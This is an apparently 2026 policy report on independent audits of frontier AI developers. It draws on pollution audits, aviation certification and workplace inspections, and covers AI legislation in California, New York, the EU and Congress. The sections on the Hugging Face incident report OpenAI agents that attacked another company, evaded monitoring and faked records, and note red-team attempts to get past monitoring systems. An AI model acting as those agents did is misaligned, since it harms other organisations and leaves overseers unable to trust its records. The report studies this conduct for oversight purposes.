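- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- **Rechecks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

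Near the end of the second year, engineers also rechecked some plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for soot and other particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

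The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had rarely punished anyone.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes supported one another. An auditor could simply pocket a higher fee if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecks would do less if auditors could still win customers with a reputation for leniency. They found signs that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate effect in the second year, but they did not test this by random assignment.

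Rechecking works only if a second person can repeat the measurement. An engineer can measure soot twice, but nobody can measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. A second auditor could still check whether a developer ran a promised test, or repeat the test. The Gujarat method is therefore better suited to checking whether a developer kept its commitments than whether its model is safe.

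### Familiar auditors and borrowed inspectors

Research on the factories that supply global brands also suggests that who pays for an audit affects its results. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

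This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's because nobody assigned the auditors at random or rechecked their work. A factory that paid for its own audit may have had fewer violations to find. But the results suggest that auditors' competence and their independence from the audited company both matter, so a regulator should be reluctant to give up either.

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator gives up independence to get expertise. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, because it lacks the staff and specialized knowledge to do everything itself. Boeing paid the salaries of the about 1,500 people who did this work at the company, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them.

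While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave a flight-control program called MCAS more power to push the plane's nose down. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change and that key FAA engineers did not know about it. Faulty sensor readings triggered the program on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

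A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the program in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

These employees were insiders with official authority, so their failure is weak evidence about external auditors. They more closely resemble a developer's own safety staff, whose judgments regulators mostly have to accept. The FAA's engineers also relied on documents that described an earlier version of the program, and the same could easily happen to someone auditing an AI model that changes every week.

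### What investigators could examine at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let in three outside investigators. They were Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July 2026, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the test had contributed to the behavior.

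The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could study the agents' conduct in great detail, but not the company's. A regulator would surely want to know why OpenAI let the tests resume after a team of employees had seen agents getting online in May, but the investigators had no mandate to ask.

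The investigators had unusually good evidence on the agents. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. The original plan was only two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and provided far more data, and they substantially revised their report each time. A company could stop after the first two days and still announce an independent investigation.

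The investigators also checked whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This was a small version of Gujarat's rechecks, and it made OpenAI's selection of the data much less of a concern.

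Other problems were harder to solve. The investigators could not run the research model that had led the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had faked, although the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious. Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. Sol made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

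A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted AI investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. METR itself has called for deeper investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR wants, including the ability to search training data for similar behavior.

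The security firm CrowdStrike looked at more of OpenAI's response. OpenAI brought it in to validate key findings and suggest improvements, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But CrowdStrike worked as an adviser to OpenAI, not as an auditor who reports to the public.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR had much more time for its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

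METR examined figures on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to use the unreleased models itself.

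This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its published August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and wrote that the true figure was plausibly above 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the figure as roughly 2 would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was not clearly false, but someone who read only that could not have known how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

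The public still cannot check much of METR's work. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

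METR's other reviews of Anthropic this year relied more on what the company told it. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used benchmark scores from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview, along with a few tests of its own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published for METR in October, was based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They had started the review before Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators, and they expected better terms in future.

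| Review in 2026 | Main evidence | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI incident | Transcripts, agents' messages, interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed little that mattered to the conclusions |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's scores and answers; limited testing | Could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review; did neither |
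| Research acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

Anthropic redacted nothing in the review of its own document but heavily redacted the review based on internal data. This is unsurprising, since an auditor who sees only a company's report learns few secrets. An unredacted audit report may therefore be a sign that the auditor saw very little.

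METR's staff have also tested safeguards directly. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get around Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This kind of work comes closest to checking conduct, because it shows whether a safeguard catches the auditor's attack, regardless of what the company has written about the safeguard.

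METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment, but it still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its findings could decline the next review. Anthropic has not done this so far. In May, METR criticized the company's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that was small and poorly framed, and three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This is only one example, so it is not evidence that other companies would do the same.

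### What the laws and bills require

All of these investigations were voluntary, and the laws in California and New York require nothing of the kind.

| Rule | Is outside review compulsory? | Who chooses the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | The developer, if it wants one |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | The developer, if it wants one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer |
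| EU Code of Practice | Usually, for companies that sign | The provider |
| EU AI Act | When the Commission decides to evaluate a model | The Commission |

Illinois forbids the most obvious conflicts of interest, such as a fee that depends on the result. But the auditor will know that the developer can hire someone else next year. Gujarat's certification and rotation rules did not solve that problem, and Illinois has no random rechecks. Large American accounting or security firms may be more careful than Gujarat's auditors because they may have more of a reputation to protect.

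How much the Illinois audit can check also depends on what counts as a document. Auditors can demand unredacted documents, and test logs arguably qualify. They may have to negotiate for the chance to question staff or run the model. An auditor who gets neither would mostly be checking paperwork.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, outside evaluators test the model itself. A provider can go without them if its model is similar to an older one, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The provider chooses the evaluators and judges whether they are qualified. The Commission's own evaluations avoid this conflict of interest, but they happen only if the AI Office decides that a case deserves one.

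Two California bills from 2025 tried to build a market for AI auditors. The 2025 text of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and withdraw approval from any body that lost its independence from the industry. Certification would be voluntary, but an early version would have given developers that had it a defense against lawsuits over injuries their models caused.

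Supporters could reasonably hope that expert bodies would update their standards faster than legislators can. But a developer could choose among the approved bodies and would presumably pay the one it chose. If several were competing for a handful of large customers, each would have a reason to be slightly more lenient than the others. The legal defense would make this worse, because a certificate could save a developer far more than the audit cost.

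The 2025 text of AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a public register of AI auditors, restrict their conflicts of interest and let people report their misconduct to the state. It would not require any developer to have an audit, and audited companies would still choose and pay their auditors. A register would help the state find and remove dishonest auditors, but only if someone noticed the dishonesty. In Gujarat, the state already had that power, but only the engineers' rechecks revealed how many readings were false.

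### Would strict independence leave too few auditors?

Very few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and most of those who do have worked for a developer or want access to one. METR, for example, has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it also gives technical help to the European AI Office. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave only generalists, who would be easy to mislead. In the supply-chain research, less experienced and less trained audit teams reported fewer violations, which supports this worry.

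Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under the old and new systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants where the regulator's terms applied, so the reform did not depend on finding more honest auditors. More auditors also volunteered for the new system than it needed, partly because it paid enough to do the job properly. A government could keep a short list of qualified AI auditors, assign one to each developer and pay them from a common fund. Illinois and New York already charge large developers for part of the cost of supervision, so they have a way to collect the money.

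Finding enough auditors looks feasible. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, or half a person-year, for a single question. If each of the ten topics in a safety framework took as much work, auditing ten developers would take a little over 50 person-years. That is probably more than the field can supply today, but far less than a large accounting firm devotes to its biggest clients. Philanthropists can help fund the work. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months without taking fees from the companies it reviews.

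Other safeguards require less expertise. The supply-chain study found that familiarity was a problem when the same individual auditor returned, so an organization could send different people each year. A regulator could also have a second team recheck a small random part of each audit, which would take far fewer experts than repeating the whole audit.

Developers have a legitimate interest in who audits them, because an auditor with access to model weights or research plans is a target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A regulator could let a developer reject an assigned auditor for a specific security reason, but require it to accept the next qualified auditor on the list.

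## How are the rules themselves changed after they pass?

Outside reviews of frontier AI developers were mostly voluntary in 2026, but California officials now propose to require them. Their proposal is one of many attempts to change AI laws that legislators have already passed.

| Change | Effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Omnibus | Postpones duties on high-risk systems; adds a ban on sexual-abuse imagery | Law |
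| Amendments to New York's RAISE Act | Lower fines and no ban on dangerous releases; a new oversight office | Law, in effect from January |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | State approval of outside verifiers and a register of auditors | Law, but developers need not use them |
| Trump's Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits and funding pressure against state AI laws | Order; cannot repeal a state law |
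| FRONTIER Act | National rules that override some state ones | Bill in Congress |
| Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 | Deadlines for state agencies and a study of stricter rules | Order; cannot amend SB 53 |
| California's November report | State safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and emergency shutdowns | Proposal |

The loosening in Europe and New York is already law, while most of the tightening is still a proposal.

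### Later dates in Europe, lower fines in New York

The European Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025. Duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

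The Commission said the delay was needed because companies could not prepare properly when technical standards were late and many countries had not yet named the authorities that would supervise them. But postponing a duty until its standards are ready gives the regulated companies more time whenever the standards are late, and experts from those companies hold many of the seats on the committees that write the standards.

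Legislators did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. The stated reason for delay hardly applied to providers of those models, because they already had the Code of Practice to work from. They had also been subject to the duties since August 2025 and had paid for much of the compliance work. The same package tightened one rule by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

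New York changed the RAISE Act before it took effect. Governors there often sign a bill only if its sponsors promise to amend it, and Governor Hochul did so here. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the ban and cut both maximum fines by 90%.

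The ban was probably the greater loss. It would have let the state object to a dangerous release even if the company had followed its own safety plan. In exchange, New York got an oversight office that can make rules, which the June text did not provide. That office could matter more than the fines in the long run.

### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can preempt, or override, state law by passing a statute, but it has not done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. According to LawAI, the moratorium would have removed all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with almost nothing. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were trying again by November.

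President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces three steps:

- In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
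- In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act.

None of these steps repeals a state law. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, but a judge has to decide the case. A policy statement gives an agency's view of existing law, and courts do not have to agree with it. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois therefore still stand.

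But federal pressure may work without a court victory. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covered high-risk uses of AI. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's politicians had been arguing about the act since it passed and had already delayed it once.

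The most serious effort in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 draft bill would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could reach all three state frontier laws. LawAI opposed the draft in that form but thought it would be an excellent first step with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

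Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state frontier laws. On 19 November Trahan called instead for a federal floor, which would leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the chances of a federal floor in that chamber.

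A federal floor would let states keep "more protective" laws, which is another phrase somebody would have to interpret. For example, New York requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. If a federal law allowed 15 days but covered many more kinds of incident, a court would have to decide which law was more protective.

### What California gave up to pass SB 53

SB 53 was a second attempt. In 2024 legislators passed SB 1047, also by Scott Wiener, which would have required the largest developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. According to Kuang, it would also have made them more clearly liable for harm. OpenAI and several other large developers fought the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but feared the bill would hold back useful innovation.

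Newsom then convened a group of researchers, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations. The new bill focused on disclosure and left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the broader liability. Newsom was willing to sign this narrower bill, and New York and Illinois largely copied the resulting law.

Wiener now says SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. His claim is fairly strong for incident reporting, because the bill's final text included, as one kind of reportable incident, a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested. Such behavior was reportable even if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. OpenAI's agents fit that description much better than they fit those in SB 53.

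The incident would still have had to demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have disputed that it did, as it could under SB 53.

The bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident once they had good reason to believe it had occurred. If OpenAI reached that point on 20 July, its report was due on 23 July, two days after it had told the public. A report in May would have been far more useful, but what staff had seen by then probably would not have met the bill's test.

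SB 1047 would probably have done less to prevent the attack. Its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk made an exception for training and reasonable evaluation, and the agents were taking a test. The shutdown requirement did cover training, but a company has to notice a problem before it can shut anything down, and OpenAI took about eight days to trace the attack to its own agents. A yearly audit might have caught the missing monitoring software. Wiener is right that the earlier bill was better suited to such an incident, but it is far from certain that it would have stopped this one.

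### How the attack reopened the debate

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that advocates keep proposals ready until a problem makes politicians receptive to them. For example, Congress argued for well over a decade about who should pay for oil spills, then passed the Oil Pollution Act within 17 months of the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989.

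In California, the Hugging Face attack similarly exposed how narrow SB 53's reporting duty was and weakened opposition to stricter rules. On 21 August OpenAI became the first major lab to ask for changes to the act, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely matches what happened to Hugging Face. It would exclude a model that evaded its developer's monitoring but stayed inside the company's network, though such evasion could be an earlier sign of the same danger.

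The legislative session was nearly over by then, and the definition was still on the governor's list of possible changes a month later. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, gave state agencies until 16 November to study at least four amendments:

- independent verifiers working on site at large frontier developers;
- independent checks of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
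- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which outsiders would keep testing;
- a definition of critical safety incidents that covers more losses of control.

Much of what Newsom was now asking how to do resembles SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier. The order did not change any developer's duties, but it set deadlines for carrying out SB 813 and AB 1405, the two auditing laws he had signed earlier that month.

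The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the agencies' report, which went further. Under that report, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

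Baseline standards would be the largest change, because SB 53 lets each developer choose what to promise. Legislators would first have to decide whether "all" includes small companies, which SB 53 mostly exempts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wants Newsom to call a special session before then (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

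Members of Congress from both parties cited the attack in July when they introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

In June, before the attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and federal power to block risky models. Anthropic's accompanying framework would have evaluators rated and assigned to developers, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic would accept Congress overriding state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict. Amodei called for outside monitoring again in September, when he urged a slowdown in AI development. Kuang reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they will commit to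 outside monitoring.

### Why would a company ask for stricter rules?

OpenAI may simply have been alarmed by what its models did, since it had paused some training and spent heavily on security. A company that takes such precautions also has an honest reason to want a law, because competitors could otherwise overtake it by skipping them. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily.

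OpenAI's concern for its reputation would explain the timing equally well. It had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, and it changed its position a month after its own models attacked another company. Asking for regulation let it appear responsible while it was explaining a failure. At the time, it had not said whether it would monitor its models during training if legislators refused to require that.

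The third possibility is an advantage over competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of the AI company AI Squared, who thinks the new duties could form a "moat" around established companies, though he accepts that the safeguards may be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that start-ups often cannot absorb compliance costs that large firms can. But SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so the advantage would be small unless legislators lowered the revenue threshold.

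Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered, but legislators do not really need to know, because they can judge a company's proposed text by what it leaves out. OpenAI's proposed definition would have fixed little beyond the defect that had just caused embarrassment.

### Which reforms last?

A stricter law would still depend on officials to write its detailed rules. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, left much of its content to agencies and set deadlines for many of their rules. The law firm Davis Polk counted 279 deadlines that had passed by July 2013, and agencies had not issued final rules for 172 of them (62%). After five years, agencies had completed about 64% of all the rules the act required, including those without a deadline.

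Joint decisions caused some of the delay. Five agencies had to agree on the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, and they finished more than two years late. Other rules were undone after they were issued. The Securities and Exchange Commission had until April 2011 to make oil, gas and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. It issued a rule in 2012, but a court threw it out. It issued another in 2016, which Congress cancelled the next year, and a third in 2020. The section of the act requiring the rule stayed in place throughout.

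SB 53 largely avoided this problem because developers' duties could take effect without an agency first writing rules. California's newer plans are more exposed to it. The state has until 1 May 2027 just to publish how it will select independent verifiers, and baseline safety standards would be much harder to write than that selection process.

Even enacted reforms can be undone. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress closed the agency that had set fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their networks and business plans around competition. Few people then had both the means and the desire to go back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which lowered rates and closed loopholes, was less durable. The committees that had granted the loopholes kept their power,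 and lobbyists soon won many new ones.

Patashnik concluded that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and gives people reasons to invest in the new one. Public approval when the reform is signed matters much less. The evidence is a modest number of cases that Patashnik selected, mostly about subsidies, taxes and markets rather than safety.

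Europe's experience fits the argument reasonably well, since legislators postponed duties that had not started and kept those that companies had already organized around. SB 53 has required less investment from companies, because a safety framework costs little to write. An audit requirement would create firms and professionals whose income depended on it, and they would lobby to keep it. They would also lobby over what an audit has to include, while developers would still be paying most of them.

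## Which design features have narrowed the gap in other fields?

California's legislators will have to choose among proposals for outside audits, on-site verifiers and baseline standards when they return in January. Governments have tried similar measures in factories, power plants and offices for decades, and researchers have measured the effects of several.

Some of these measurements are more trustworthy than others. In a randomized trial, companies are chosen for inspection at random, so a later difference between inspected and uninspected companies is probably due to the inspection. In a quasi-experiment, researchers compare companies that a rule covers with similar companies that it doesn't, and something other than the rule may explain part of the difference. The evidence on inspectors who work permanently on site is mostly case histories.

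### Random inspections

The best-known study of workplace inspections is *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012). It compared 409 Californian workplaces that the safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not picked. At the inspected workplaces, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26% relative to the others. The true fall in injuries could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 18%. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

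In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) compared the analysis to that of a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor's review, however, classes the study as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate, because the researchers did not have the list from which the inspection agency had drawn workplaces. They had to build their own comparison group by matching workplaces on industry and region. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip selected workplaces.

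The same three researchers later studied a larger federal program that did use a lottery. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, listed workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate and often chose at random which ones to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 of these workplaces. Those randomly chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years than those not chosen. If inspections had no effect, a difference that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

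The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. This is the estimated effect of an actual inspection, over a longer period than the 3% estimate covers. The 3% estimate compares all the workplaces OSHA chose for inspection with all those it did not, although OSHA never reached about a fifth of the first group and later visited a quarter of the second. The 3% estimate is still the safer guide to what such a program achieves, because the researchers committed to that analysis in advance.

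None of these studies tests whether surprise makes inspections more effective. OSHA inspectors normally arrive unannounced, so there were no announced visits for comparison. Air pollution monitoring provides better evidence that advance warning weakens a check. Monitors sampled the air on published dates, and the air was cleaner on those dates.

### Letting inspectors choose their targets

A lottery is fair and hard to predict, but it sends inspectors to many places where little is wrong. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what extra random visits add, working with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the same four researchers also ran the auditor experiment. The trial covered 960 plants, according to J-PAL, the research network behind it. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants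 and assigned the extra visits at random.

Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that plants in the program's treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them, and the plants improved their compliance only slightly.

The researchers' explanation is that officials already knew which plants to visit. When officials chose for themselves, they visited half of the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to pollute most as often as ten times a year. The extra random visits therefore went mostly to plants that officials had good reason to leave alone. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the visits officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. That estimate comes from a simulation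 based on a model of how plants and officials behave, so it is less certain than the trial's results. Officials still had poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

The American results point the same way. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to help most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Both methods depend on past injury records, without which a regulator would be guessing. A sensible compromise is to let inspectors choose most of their targets and to draw the rest at random, so that they can find out what their own choices miss.

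### Making companies plan

California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to plan. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* and explained when it makes sense. A regulator can instead tell companies which equipment to use, which works best when they are alike enough for one solution to suit them all. It can also set a limit on the harm and let each company decide how to meet it, but then the regulator must be able to measure the harm. If companies differ and the harm is hard to measure, requiring each company to analyze its own risks and write a plan may be the best remaining option.

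Coglianese and Lazer examined rules that require companies to plan how they will control their own risks, drawing on food safety, industrial safety and toxic chemicals. Meat processors, for instance, have to identify the steps at which contamination could occur and set controls for each. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that such rules can work but involve regulators more deeply in a company's affairs than other kinds of rule. Someone has to check both the plan and whether the company follows it, and "good management" is an ambiguous standard for either task.

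*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) gives the best estimate of whether planning changes outcomes. It compares facilities in 14 American states that had adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals with facilities in states that had not. The rules required facilities to review their production and set their own goals for reducing risk. Massachusetts did not require them to carry out their plans. Reported toxic releases at regulated facilities still fell by nearly 30% relative to facilities in the other states.

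The effect lasted about six years and then faded, probably because the first plans led to cheap improvements, such as replacing a solvent or fixing a leak, and later plans led to fewer. Planning may also have become routine for the people who filled in the forms. Similarly, part of the gap between laboratory and road results in the European fuel test returned after the reform.

States chose whether to adopt these rules, so states with planning laws may also have differed in other ways. A larger problem is that the facilities reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of these state programs, also found effects on releases, but notes that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures depending on whether regulators can verify them. Facilities that fall just below a reporting threshold also disappear from the data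 even though they still pollute. Bennear estimated in a 2008 article that this could account for as much as 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that these strategies deserve wider use but are not reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection. That seems right for the toxic-chemical rules. SB 53 is stronger in one respect, because a developer has to follow the plan it writes. But that also gives the developer a reason to promise less in the plan. Facilities in Massachusetts did not have that reason, because they did not have to follow their plans.

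### Putting someone in charge

A plan needs someone to carry it out, but Edelman's research suggested that offices and officers inside a company might be mostly for show. *Best practices or best guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tested this for corporate diversity programs. It used federal workforce records for 708 private employers from 1971 to 2002, and a survey of when each employer adopted each program, to measure how the makeup of management changed afterwards.

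Programs that made someone responsible for results worked best. After an employer set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19%. The odds rose by about 27% for black women and 12% for black men. Full-time diversity staff also helped. Diversity training and performance evaluations aimed to reduce managers' biases. They did little by themselves but worked better at employers that had also made someone responsible for results.

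The study was observational. An employer that appoints a committee may already be more serious about hiring women and minorities, and the researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in their data or stayed constant over time. The comparison between programs is more persuasive, because an employer that wanted to look good could have bought training as easily as it appointed a committee. Employers subject to federal affirmative-action rules also got better results from some programs. These employers had to answer to the government and usually gave a particular manager that responsibility.

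Outside pressure also matters for promises of self-regulation. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under a federal policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these facilities followed through.

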